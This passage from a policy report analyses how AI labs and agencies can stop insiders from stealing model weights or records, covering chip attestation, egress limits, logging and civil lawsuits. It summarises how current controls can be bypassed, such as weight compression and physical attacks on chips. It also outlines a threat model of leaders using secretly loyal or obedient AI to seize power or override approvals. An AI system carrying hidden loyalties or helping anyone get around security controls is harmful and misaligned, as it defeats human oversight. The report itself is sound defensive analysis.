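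1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which identifies the chip and which the rest of the machine cannot read.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. A separate key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on a list of approved software. Only then does it release the key that unlocks the weights, in a form that only that chip can use.
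5. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected area and encrypts any sensitive data before sending it to other parts of the machine.

An administrator who copies the stored weights file gets only encrypted data. If the administrator changes the software to output the weights, the software's fingerprint no longer matches and the key server does not release the decryption key.

The main weakness of confidential computing is physical access. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that someone who can reach the machines can defeat the protection on current chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Confidential computing therefore offers much more protection against an administrator working remotely than against a technician in the data centre. It still needs guards, locks and a rule that nobody works on the machines alone.

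The technicians may work for a different company, since AI developers rent many of their machines from cloud providers. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted cloud providers' staff and executives among the insiders that Anthropic has promised to protect against. This led to a dispute, but whichever side is right, these people can be in a better position to tamper with a chip than most of Anthropic's own employees.

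Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the machine's main processor for part of their protection, so a flaw in that processor can expose what is on the AI chip. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control access to its own memory, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. They also warn that an attacker might leak data by combining several individually approved operations. Possible solutions are to have the chip check the order of operations or to allow only bundles that have already been tested. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a company has to ask for them long before it buys the chips.

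Even a chip with no security flaws would run any software on the approved list, so someone who can add to that list alone can add a program that outputs the weights. Confidential computing therefore narrows the group a company has to trust from everyone who runs the machines to the few people who approve the software. Those people should need each other's approval to add anything to the list.

The technology works better for serving a finished model to customers than for research. A company serving a model can run the same approved software for weeks, while researchers may change their code many times a day. The technology also does little to protect know-how that researchers have to read, or a benefits file that a caseworker has to see on a screen.

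### Limiting how much can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they got in. The table applies this to assets of different sizes.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
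|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same weights, compressed 16-fold | 62.5 gigabytes | 1.4 hours | 6 days |
| Personal records | 10 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| 2,000 pages of research notes | 6 megabytes | Half a second | 48 seconds |

The limit works well for weights because they are much larger than anything most researchers need to send out. A database of personal records is much closer in size to ordinary traffic. To make 10 gigabytes of records take 93 days to send, an agency would have to cut its connection to 10 kilobits a second. At that speed, a one-megabyte email attachment would take 13 minutes. Almost any usable connection is fast enough to send out know-how.

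Compression weakens the limit. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief willing to retrain the model a little afterwards could compress the weights far more than companies normally do. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold, and after retraining, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge was only 1.6% lower. Their results suggest that larger models might compress further, though the researchers did not get a large model working again at the most extreme setting.

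The 16-fold figure probably overstates the danger for some current models, because it starts from 16-bit weights. Kimi K3's published weights average only about 4.5 bits each. Compressing them as far as Brown and colleagues compressed their small model would reduce the file from 1.56 terabytes to about 400 gigabytes, and the time needed to send it out at 1 megabit a second from 144 days to 37. A company should still base its limit on the smallest useful copy of the weights rather than on the size of the file it stores.

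A company that sells access to its model has a harder problem because it has to send answers to customers. If ten million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the limit can't be lower than about 300 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use the whole connection would need less than four days to remove a terabyte. If the thief had to hide the weights inside ordinary answers and could use only 1% of the traffic, the theft would take 11 months.

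A company can reduce this risk by compressing its model's answers. Text compresses much better than weights do, so the company can then set a tighter limit on outgoing data without its customers noticing. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests letting the most capable model answer only very short questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full reply for the customer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's working notes from its replies before they leave the protected network.

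Another approach is to check that the outgoing data really is the model's output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether answers on its live service come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company started signing all its internal model traffic, which has already caught one harmless fault. The prototype is designed to detect tampering with the model's output, so it would not stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building.

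### Drives and cloud copies

Network limits don't stop an insider who can plug in a portable drive. A fast drive can copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their analysis, which assumes that the attacker has no physical access and must use the network.

A company has to block removable media on every machine that can read the weights, because an insider will use any machine it misses. It can disable the ports, lock the machines away and search people who leave the room. None of this is technically difficult.

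Companies sometimes have a good reason to move model weights on a drive. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for the network limit. The people who carry the drive should not also have the key, because the official procedure would then be the easiest way to steal the weights.

Cloud storage creates a similar gap. If a company keeps its weights with a cloud provider, an employee might copy them to another customer's account at the same provider without using the connection that the company limits. Anthropic says its technical controls prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its protected area.

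### Why logging is weaker by itself

Logs reveal a theft but do not prevent it. They also deter an insider much less if a pardon is likely, as the earlier worked example showed.

Even if nobody is ever punished, logging is much more useful when a transfer is slow enough to interrupt. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day and count the theft as a failure if someone notices before it finishes. If that chance is 5%, a thief who needs 93 days has less than a 1% chance of finishing. The chance rises to about 74% for a transfer that takes six days and 95% for one that takes 22 hours.

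Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company limits outgoing data partly because a large transfer then stands out and security systems can block it. Setting the limits also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its monitoring.

An incident at Anthropic in 2026 shows the strength and weakness of responding after the fact. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could do this for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes without needing a prosecutor, but its own monitoring had apparently not raised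 the alarm. Nobody took any weights or customer data.

Monitoring can also produce more alerts than people can read. The AI system that Anthropic uses to look for harmful actions by its AI coding tool raises about 10,000 alerts a week. Other software filters and summarises these, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. That system monitors AI models rather than employees, but a company that logged every employee's file access would have the same problem. It makes sense to let software cut off a suspicious transfer automatically and have a person decide later whether to restore it.

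Administrators may be able to delete the logs of their own actions. To guard against this, a company can send a copy of each entry straight to a system that a different team controls, or that a different organisation controls if senior managers might protect the insider.

Brown and colleagues also recommend hiding a watermark in the weights so that the company can recognise a stolen copy. This is cheap and could help show where the copy came from, but only after the theft and only if the company can examine the copy. Against an insider who expects no punishment, the watermark is mainly useful as evidence in a civil case.

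### What the laboratories have deployed, and what it costs

Anthropic has published the most detail about its controls. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten notable ones, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, a ban on unapproved software on employees' devices, and automatic detection of unusual behaviour. The list does not include confidential computing. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes a statement from OpenAI that it relies on access controls, egress controls, monitoring and insider-risk programmes. A separate OpenAI statement on its work with foreign governments mentions hardware-backed security and continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models.

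These descriptions come from the companies themselves and give little detail about how strict the controls are. A limit on outgoing data, for example, could be 1 megabit a second or 10,000. In 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, any one of which would be enough for an insider.

Anthropic also doesn't claim that its current protections would stop the most dangerous insiders. Its threat model excludes "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the model weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary researcher who can ask to use the weights therefore counts as sophisticated, regardless of technical skill, and so would a politically protected employee in the same position. The company's approval rule still applies to these people, but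 Anthropic says that defending against them requires more investment than it has made so far.

Stronger controls slow down research. If 100 researchers each make three requests a day and wait ten minutes for each approval, together they lose 50 hours a day, the equivalent of about six full-time researchers. Thiergart considers the strict compartments typical of secret government programmes too costly for AI companies. The draft SL5 standard's limits on outgoing data may make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

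It is also hard to predict how much isolating networks would disrupt work. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much productivity it would lose, and planned to run some models in such environments soon. It had put most of its effort into computing and had not focused on physical security to match.

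New safeguards can disrupt AI development. In 2026, OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error) while it added safeguards. The company had not said when the run would resume when Abdullahi covered the changes in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI seems to have been responding to its models' capabilities rather than to risks from its employees, but security measures against insiders could cause similar delays.

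A company can make security less of a burden by applying the strictest rules only to its best models. Researchers can test many ideas on smaller models outside the protected network and use the best models' weights only when they need them. This leaves know-how less well protected, since much of it is in the code for those smaller experiments.

### When superiors order the controls off

All four controls have settings that someone can change: who has access, who can approve requests, which software may run and how much data may leave. If the chief executive or an agency head can change these settings alone, an insider with their support doesn't need to defeat the controls. The superior can add the insider to the access list or raise the data limit.

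Controls can also fail without an order, as happened at the Treasury, where staff skipped basic precautions for a DOGE employee.

A company can start by protecting its security settings as carefully as its model weights. Changes should need several approvals and take effect only after a delay, so that others have time to object. Requiring physical work for a change also helps. An administrator can raise a limit in software in seconds, perhaps unnoticed, but replacing network equipment takes a technician, a visit and usually some explanation. Each person involved can refuse to take part or report the change.

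Automatic tests can reveal unannounced changes. Anthropic, for example, runs tests to check that two machines cannot exchange data when they shouldn't be able to. If someone removed the barrier between them, the test would fail. Such tests help against a superior only if the results also go to someone the superior doesn't control, such as the board or an outside auditor.

The hardest part is making certification independent of the company's leadership. Under the draft SL5 standard, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that its buildings meet the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A chief executive who can dismiss the security officer can probably also get the certificate signed, either by that officer or by a replacement.

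The same applies to approvers. Two employees in different departments both answer to the chief executive, and they might lose their jobs if they refused him. The chance that both approve a theft he has ordered could therefore be much higher than the 5% in the earlier calculation. At least one approver should work for an organisation that the chief executive does not control. The company could hold one part of a key and an outside custodian the other, with a second custodian holding a backup in case the first goes out of business. The custodian would be too slow for everyday work but could approve changes to the rules, which are much less frequent.

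An outside custodian could be bribed or hacked, or could block a change that the company urgently needs. But neither the custodian nor the company could unlock anything alone, so a corrupt custodian would still need help from inside the company.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues for security that is "robust against senior executives". It focuses mainly on the risk that a company's leaders or a head of state could use very capable AI to seize power, rather than on employees stealing files. Leaders might demand exclusive access to the best models, supposedly for security, or secretly train them to be loyal to one person. Forethought recommends that developers audit their models for hidden loyalties, share information about what the models can do, and give several independent organisations access to them. These measures would also make it harder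 for leaders to secretly help an insider.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but thinks no single person could remove some of them, such as government oversight and terms of service that software enforces. It also argues that leaders may never think seriously about seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity, so even imperfect obstacles can help. The argument seems reasonable for theft too. A chief executive might approve a quiet exception for a friend but hesitate if it required an outside custodian's consent and left a permanent record.

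Government oversight is a weaker safeguard when the insider's protector runs the government. A regulator that reports to the president could be a good check on a company's chief executive but a very poor one on an ally of the president. Approvers who answer to a court, a state government or a foreign partner would be more independent, but a company might have good reasons not to give them any control over its most valuable asset.

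AI could make this problem worse. Forethought warns that leaders may replace employees with AI systems that obey them. If such a system approves access requests, the second approval becomes a formality, because the system will accept whatever its leaders have told it to. Forethought therefore recommends that AI systems used in research refuse to help anyone get around security. Companies should probably also keep human approvers for the most serious actions, even when AI could be faster.

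Superiors pose an even greater threat to government databases. An agency head often has legal authority over the records, and can order staff to open an account or replace those who refuse. Requiring approval from a second agency may not help much, because both agency heads answer to the same president. An agency can limit the damage by keeping its databases separate, with different keys, and by deleting records it no longer needs. Deletion is the more lasting protection, because a later agency head can reverse almost any restriction on access.

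## Company lawsuits against insiders

If technical controls fail, or someone in charge turns them off, a company can still sue the insider. It doesn't need a prosecutor to agree, and a presidential pardon doesn't end the lawsuit. But the company can recover from the insider only what the insider has, which is usually far less than a leading model's weights are worth.

### Why a pardon leaves private claims standing

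A pardon covers only federal crimes, so a company can still sue for its own losses (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Congressional Research Service (2017) wrote in an earlier note that a pardon can't "directly" absolve someone of civil liability.

A pardon can still make a lawsuit harder to win. A company can often use a criminal conviction to prove the same facts in its own case, but an insider pardoned before trial has no conviction. Federal agents may also stop gathering evidence. But the company only has to show that its account is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than a prosecutor has to meet.

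The U.S. Supreme Court decided an important precedent, *Knote v. United States*, in 1877. The case was a claim against the government, not a private lawsuit. The government had seized a man's property for alleged treason under a Civil War confiscation law, sold it for $11,000 and paid the money into the Treasury. President Andrew Johnson then pardoned everyone who had joined the rebellion, and the man asked for the money. The court refused, holding that a pardon frees offenders from the consequences of their offence but doesn't take away rights that others have already acquired, such as those of someone who bought the confiscated property.

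According to the same opinion, the man could have recovered the money if the court, or an officer under the president's control, had still held it. A pardon similarly puts a victim's unpaid restitution at risk, but a judgment in the company's own lawsuit doesn't depend on the criminal case.

### What a company can claim

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The court can award the owner's actual loss plus any gain to the thief not already counted in that loss, or it can award a reasonable royalty instead. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can raise the total to as much as three times the ordinary damages.

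Many courts have measured the thief's gain by the development costs the thief avoided, according to the National Law Review. Someone who stole a model that cost $200 million to train could therefore owe $200 million in ordinary damages and up to $600 million in total. But in *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the federal appeals court in New York threw out an award based on avoided costs, because the owner's secrets had kept their value and an injunction had already stopped the other company from using them.

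An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can issue one even if the theft of a trade secret has only been threatened, and can order the insider to take steps to protect the secret. But the judge can't use the Act to stop someone from taking a new job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, "not merely on the information the person knows". This makes it easier to get an order about copied files than about know-how in an engineer's head.

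In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also order the seizure of a drive or laptop without warning the insider. This is the closest a company can get to a search warrant. The company must show, among other things, that the insider actually has the secret and would hide or destroy it if warned. It must also describe the secret and say where it is, as far as it reasonably can. The company must post security in case the seizure is wrongful, and the judge must hold a hearing within seven days.

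Seizure also depends on the federal government, because a federal law enforcement officer must carry it out and the company's own staff may not take part. The US Marshals, who normally enforce federal court orders, belong to the Justice Department, so a president who wanted to protect the insider would have some power over them. But defying a judge's order would be much more conspicuous than declining to prosecute.

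Breach of contract is often easier to prove than trade secret theft, because most AI company employees have signed a confidentiality agreement and the company doesn't have to show that every file they took qualifies as a trade secret. The hard part is usually calculating damages. Employees also owe their employer a duty of loyalty, and someone who secretly works for a competitor may have to give back part of their pay.

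Computer fraud is a weaker claim. In its 2021 *Van Buren* decision, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the federal law against it also lets victims sue for "damage" or "loss", but held that the law does not cover the misuse of files someone was entitled to open. A researcher who is allowed to read the weights and copies them to a personal drive has therefore probably not broken this law, while one who gets into a colleague's restricted folder probably has.

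Even then, the damages may be small. *SCOTUS Limits the Reach of the CFFA*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, warns that part of the court's reasoning may limit damages to harm from the intrusion itself. A company that spent $300,000 investigating a break-in and lost a $200 million model might recover only the $300,000 under this law. The claim is more useful against former employees who log in after losing their authorisation, or as an addition to a trade secret case.

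### Google's claims against Anthony Levandowski

The best test of these claims is the case of Anthony Levandowski, who helped start Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo. Google paid him about $134 million in salary and bonuses, according to bankruptcy judge Hannah Blumenstiel's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). While still at Google, he formed companies that used its confidential information to compete with it, including Otto, which worked on self-driving trucks. He negotiated secretly with Uber from autumn 2015, took Google files and resigned in January 2016. In April, Uber agreed to buy Otto and promised to cover some of the legal claims Google might bring against him.

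Waymo sued Uber over the technology, but Google took Levandowski to arbitration, in which private decision-makers hear a dispute instead of a court. Google alleged that he had broken his contracts, breached his duty of loyalty and competed unfairly. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, most of the $179 million he ended up owing was repayment of a $120 million bonus, to which the arbitrators added interest and legal fees. The arbitration was about his duties as an employee, so the sum is not an example of damages for trade secret theft.

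Google did not need a criminal case to win its arbitration against Levandowski. The arbitrators held their hearing in spring 2018 and issued an interim award of $127 million in March 2019, according to Uber's filings in CapEdge's *Google v. Levandowski & Ron; Google v. Levandowski*. Prosecutors charged Levandowski five months later. On 4 March 2020, a San Francisco court confirmed the final award, and he filed for bankruptcy within hours.

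He later pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft. In August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison but let him delay serving the sentence until the pandemic eased. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it, but he still owed Google $179 million.

Levandowski's case shows that a large private claim can survive a pardon. It's much weaker evidence that such claims deter insiders who expect a pardon, because he took the files about a year before Trump first became president. Uber had also promised to cover some of his legal costs.

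### What Uber paid and what Levandowski owed

Uber refused to pay the award. It argued that Levandowski had "secretly committed a crime" and that it would never have made the agreement if it had known, the South China Morning Post reported. Levandowski sued Uber in the bankruptcy court, and Google joined the case. All three settled in February 2022, days before a ten-day trial was due to start.

Under the settlement, Uber paid Google directly, but the public copy of the *Settlement Agreement* (2022) has the amount blacked out. Uber also paid $2 million to Levandowski's bankruptcy estate.

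Accounts put what Levandowski himself owed Google at either $25 million or $30 million. Both figures appear in his lawyers' request for court approval, Keller Benvenutti Kim's *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)* (2022). He guaranteed Google $25 million from the sale of his assets. If the sale raised more than that after costs, his obligation would rise by the excess, up to a total of $30 million. Bankruptcy would not cancel this debt.

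Uber had already paid in two related disputes. *Uber's Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber settled Waymo's lawsuit in 2018 by giving Google's parent company, Alphabet, 0.34% of its shares, worth about $245 million, and promising not to use Waymo's technology. The arbitrators had also found against Lior Ron, a colleague who left Google with Levandowski. Ron settled for $9.7 million, which Uber paid, Paresh Dave reported for Reuters in 2020.

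| Dispute | What Uber paid | What the former employee owed after settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's lawsuit against Uber | About $245 million in shares | Nothing |
| Google's award against Ron | About $9.7 million | Nothing beyond Uber's payment |
| Google's $179 million award against Levandowski | An undisclosed sum to Google and $2 million to his estate | $25–30 million |

Levandowski himself paid at most 17% of the award against him, and at most about 11% of what Google and Alphabet obtained from the three disputes. He was unusually rich for an engineer, mostly because of what Google had paid him. If he had earned an ordinary salary and taken the files to a start-up with no money, Google could have won the same arguments and collected almost nothing.

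After the settlement, Levandowski faced a dispute over whether Uber's payment to Google counted as his taxable income. Blumenstiel first ruled that it did not, because it resembled insurance. Gonzalez Rogers, a higher judge, reversed that decision in *In re: Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2023). In January 2025, four years after the pardon, Blumenstiel ruled that the payment was taxable income because Uber had paid off a debt he owed, but she did not calculate the tax.

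An employer's promise to cover an insider's legal costs removes some of the civil losses, just as a presidential pardon removes the prison sentence. A wealthy political ally could make the same promise. The tax ruling makes this protection less complete. If an ally paid a $10 million judgment for an insider whose combined tax rate was 45%, the insider would owe $4.5 million in tax, unless the ally paid that too.

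### Insiders who can't pay

The economist Steven Shavell has analysed people who are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too little money for a court award to matter. Once damages exceed an insider's assets, increasing the damages further has no effect on the insider's choice, because people can't lose more money than they have.

The expected civil loss is roughly

*d* × *w* × the smaller of *D* and *A*

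Here *d* is again the chance of detection, *w* is the chance that the company then wins and collects, *D* is the damages, and *A* is the amount of the insider's money that a court can reach.

The researcher in the earlier example could sell stolen files for $2 million and had a 50% chance of getting caught. If they have $3 million in savings and the company has an 80% chance of winning, their expected civil loss is only $1.2 million (50% × 80% × $3 million), whether the damages are $600 million or the weights are worth $10 billion. A researcher who is sure of a pardon and has no other reason to hold back would profit from the theft, because the sale price exceeds the expected loss.

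Deterrence depends heavily on whether the court can also take the proceeds. If the court could reach the $2 million from the sale, *A* would be $5 million, and the expected loss would equal the gain. An insider therefore has good reason to hide the money or take payment abroad. Levandowski moved $7 million into a charitable trust in December 2016, less than two months after Google began its arbitration. Google and Uber argued that creditors could reverse the transfer, and in the 2022 settlement the trust agreed to return the money.

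A company that wins a lawsuit can also collect from the insider's future pay. Federal law generally lets a creditor take up to a quarter of a person's take-home pay, and bankruptcy may not cancel a debt for a wilful and malicious injury. A researcher with take-home pay of $600,000 could lose $150,000 a year for many years. But few AI companies would want to hire a known thief at that salary, and a company can't easily use a California judgment to collect wages earned in Beijing.

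Shavell's analysis also helps explain why theft is a crime. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, so it is most needed when the harm is much greater than the offender's assets. A pardon removes the sanction meant to make up for the weakness of civil damages. Lawsuits can't replace that sanction when an insider steals model weights, although they could if the file were less valuable or the insider wealthier.

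### Suing whoever receives the secrets

A company can sue the recipient of its stolen secrets if the recipient knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained them improperly. This can work better than suing the employee, because the recipient often has more money. When Waymo sued Uber, Uber could pay and had a business in the United States to protect. Uber's promise not to use the technology may have been worth as much to Waymo as the shares it received in the settlement.

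Such lawsuits may also prevent thefts. A company that expects to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for accepting stolen files has a reason to check what its new employees bring with them. An insider who can't find a buyer has less to gain from stealing, whatever the president has promised. But Uber and Otto hired investigators before the purchase to check what Otto's employees had brought with them, and the deal still went ahead.

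Proving what the recipient knew can be difficult, as two cases brought by Elon Musk's company xAI illustrate. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. Within days, a federal judge in California temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In September, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026, the same judge dismissed that complaint because it contained too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to revise it.

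The order against Li came much faster than any criminal trial could have, but Levandowski's case took more than three years from Google's first filing to a court judgment, and nearly two more to settle. A company that learns of a theft early should probably seek an injunction first and damages later.

Injunctions work only on people who obey courts or whom courts can punish. The Defend Trade Secrets Act applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen or permanent resident, or if part of the act took place in the United States. A company could sue a foreign laboratory whose agent copied weights in California. To enforce a judgment, it would have to find property it could seize or persuade a foreign court to help. A lawsuit is more likely to deter a laboratory with American customers than a foreign intelligence agency, which has very little to lose.

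### Insurance

Insurance does little to help an insider pay. Insurers generally don't cover deliberate wrongdoing by the person they insure, and California law forbids such coverage. Shavell's argument also suggests that people with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance, since they would be paying to protect money they don't have.

A company can insure against employee theft, but ordinary crime policies mainly cover things like money and goods, and they often exclude trade secrets. Cyber insurance may cover an investigation or the cost of notifying customers, but not the value of a stolen model.

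Insurers would also struggle to price that loss. Blumenstiel explains that insurance works by pooling many small, independent risks, so that everyone's premiums cover the few large claims. Uber's promise to Levandowski and his colleagues didn't pool risks this way, because one dispute with Google could trigger all of it. Only a few companies have weights worth billions of dollars, and a flaw in one widely used chip or program could expose several of them at once.

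If a company did find such insurance, the insurer might require strict access limits before selling it. Those limits could be the main benefit, because a payment after a theft would help the company's shareholders but wouldn't deter the insider or get the weights back.

### When copies have spread

Damages work best when money can replace what someone lost. If a court makes an employee repay a stolen $1 million with interest, the company is roughly where it started. But if an employee steals model weights and somebody posts them online, the company can't return to where it was, even if the employee pays the damages in full.

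An injunction binds only the people in the case and those who help them, not the thousands of strangers who have already downloaded the file. The weights may also lose trade secret protection once they are widely available, so the company might have no trade secret claim against people who obtained them innocently. It would then have to rely on other laws, such as copyright, and it's uncertain how far copyright protects model weights.

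Even when a defendant cooperates, no test can prove that he has no hidden copy of a file. In the 2022 settlement, Levandowski gave Google detailed assurances that he had not used its confidential information and had destroyed it, and the companies agreed to return or destroy what was left. Google could hold him to those promises in court, but it still had to rely on his word that no copies remained.

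The people whose records an insider steals have even less to gain from the company's lawsuit. The company may recover its own losses, but a stranger still has its customers' medical histories. Customers might be able to sue the company for protecting their records badly, which would give it a reason to invest in better security.

### If the company decides not to sue

A company may be reluctant to sue an insider with powerful friends for fear of losing government contracts or facing retaliation from a regulator. A lawsuit could also reveal more about the secrets, although judges can seal sensitive documents.

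A company that waits for a friendlier government before suing may miss the filing deadline. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, it has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it. If it discovered a theft in March 2025, it would have to sue by March 2028, ten months before the presidential term ends. California allows four years to sue for breach of a written contract, which might be just long enough, but only for that claim.

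Delay can also lead a judge to deny the company an injunction, because the judge may doubt that the danger is urgent if the company has known about it for a year. Meanwhile, the insider can make more copies or move money abroad.

The company would also give up its best way of finding out what happened, because in a lawsuit it can demand documents, question the insider under oath and require others to hand over evidence. Levandowski used his right against self-incrimination to avoid answering questions in Waymo's 2017 case against Uber, but an insider who already had a pardon would find it harder to do the same.

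Failing to act against one insider may also weaken later cases against others, because the owner of a trade secret has to take reasonable steps to protect it. A single decision not to sue probably wouldn't end trade secret protection, since companies have many good reasons to avoid court. But if a company did nothing to recover model weights that it knew an employee had, defendants in later cases would cite this as evidence that it hadn't taken reasonable steps.

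Colleagues would notice as well, and might take their own confidentiality agreements less seriously.

Arbitration is a possible compromise, because it is usually more private than a lawsuit and many employment contracts already require it. A company could also adopt a rule, before any theft occurs, that its outside lawyers will seek an injunction whenever someone deliberately copies its weights. The chief executive would then have to overrule that rule to spare a well-connected employee, and the board could ask for an explanation.

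## Government data: lawsuits, state prosecution and contempt

A company can sue an employee who steals its files, but people whose tax, benefit or personnel records a federal employee misuses have a much weaker claim. They can often sue only the government, and they usually have to prove that they lost money. The employee may pay nothing, so these lawsuits do little to deter employees who no longer fear prison. Other penalties apply to the employee personally and remain in force after a federal pardon, but the president or an agency head controls several of them.

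### The Privacy Act pays only for proven losses

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to disclose a person's record without the person's written consent, with some exceptions, and requires agencies to keep records secure. One exception lets an agency's own staff see records they need for their work. The Act protects US citizens and permanent residents, and covers only records an agency looks up by name, Social Security number or another personal identifier.

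Someone whose record an agency mishandles can sue the agency but not the employee responsible. To receive money, they must prove that they suffered "actual damages" and that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully, which courts usually take to mean something worse than gross negligence. The Act sets a minimum award of $1,000, but the Supreme Court decided in *Doe v. Chao* (2004) that only people who can show some actual loss qualify for it. In that case, the Labor Department had revealed the Social Security numbers of miners claiming benefits for lung disease. One miner was very worried about identity theft but received nothing because he couldn't show that the disclosure had caused him any actual loss.

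*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) made damages even harder to obtain. The Social Security Administration had given transport investigators records showing that a pilot had HIV, and the pilot sued over the distress this caused. The Supreme Court held that he could recover damages only for financial losses. If an official described a stranger's medical file to the neighbours, the agency would therefore owe nothing unless the stranger lost money as a result, for example by losing a job.

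Even a very large breach may cost the government little per victim. In 2015, hackers stole the records of 22.1 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. The resulting lawsuit settled for $63 million, less than $3 per person affected, although only people who could show a financial loss could claim a share.

### When the government takes the employee's place

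A victim might instead sue the employee under state law for invasion of privacy. The Westfall Act of 1988 often prevents this. If the attorney general certifies that the employee was acting within the scope of the job, the United States replaces the employee as defendant.

The victim must then follow the rules for suing the government over injuries its employees cause. They have to file a claim with the agency first, normally within two years, and can't get punitive damages. The government is also exempt from many kinds of claim. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the employee stays immune even if one of these exemptions means the victim gets no compensation.

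The attorney general works for the president, so a protector could influence the certificate. But a judge can overrule it if the victim shows that the employee was acting outside the job. State law sets the test, and an act usually counts as part of the job if it was the kind of work the employee did and they meant it at least partly to serve the employer. Copying a database for an agency project could pass this test even if the project was unlawful, but selling the copy should fail it.

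### Claims under the Constitution

The Westfall Act doesn't protect employees from claims that they violated the Constitution. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal agents who had searched his home without a warrant. But the court has refused to allow any new kind of *Bivens* claim since 1980.

*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) made such claims even harder to bring. An innkeeper near the Canadian border alleged that a Border Patrol agent had shoved him to the ground, then retaliated for his complaint by prompting a tax audit. The court rejected both claims. It said judges should not create a new claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide whether to allow it. An agency's own complaints process can be a sufficient alternative, even if the victim can't take part in it or appeal.

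People suing over personal information faced this problem before *Egbert*. In 2003, officials in George W. Bush's administration told reporters that Valerie Plame worked for the CIA, which ended her secret career. She sued several of them, including Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff. In *Wilson v. Libby* (2008), a federal appeals court refused to allow her constitutional claims because Congress had already dealt with such disclosures in the Privacy Act, even though the Act doesn't cover the vice president's office. The court also held that talking to reporters was within the scope of the officials' jobs, so the Westfall Act blocked her claim against them personally for invasion of privacy. Libby was convicted of lying to investigators, but Bush commuted his prison sentence and Trump later pardoned him.

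### Tax records have stronger protection

Victims of tax snooping can claim $1,000 for each unlawful inspection or disclosure of their tax information without proving a loss, or their actual losses if these are higher. They may also get punitive damages if the offender acted wilfully or with gross negligence. If an official opened a neighbour's return five times out of curiosity, the neighbour could claim $5,000 without showing that anyone used the information.

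If the offender was a federal employee, the United States pays the damages. The victim can sue the offender personally only if the offender was not a federal employee, and it may be unclear whether a contractor counts as one. Charles Littlejohn, who leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, was a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). One victim, the investor Ken Griffin, sued the IRS and received a public apology in a 2024 settlement. Littlejohn was sentenced to five years in prison, the part of his punishment that a pardon could have removed.

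Victims also have to learn of the violation before they can sue. The IRS must notify them when prosecutors charge the offender or an agency proposes disciplinary action. If a protected insider faces neither, the victims may never learn that they have a claim.

### A record on a private drive

Suppose a federal employee copies a benefits database to a private drive, and the database includes a retired teacher's records. The teacher spends $150 replacing documents, and someone later uses her identity to steal $2,000.

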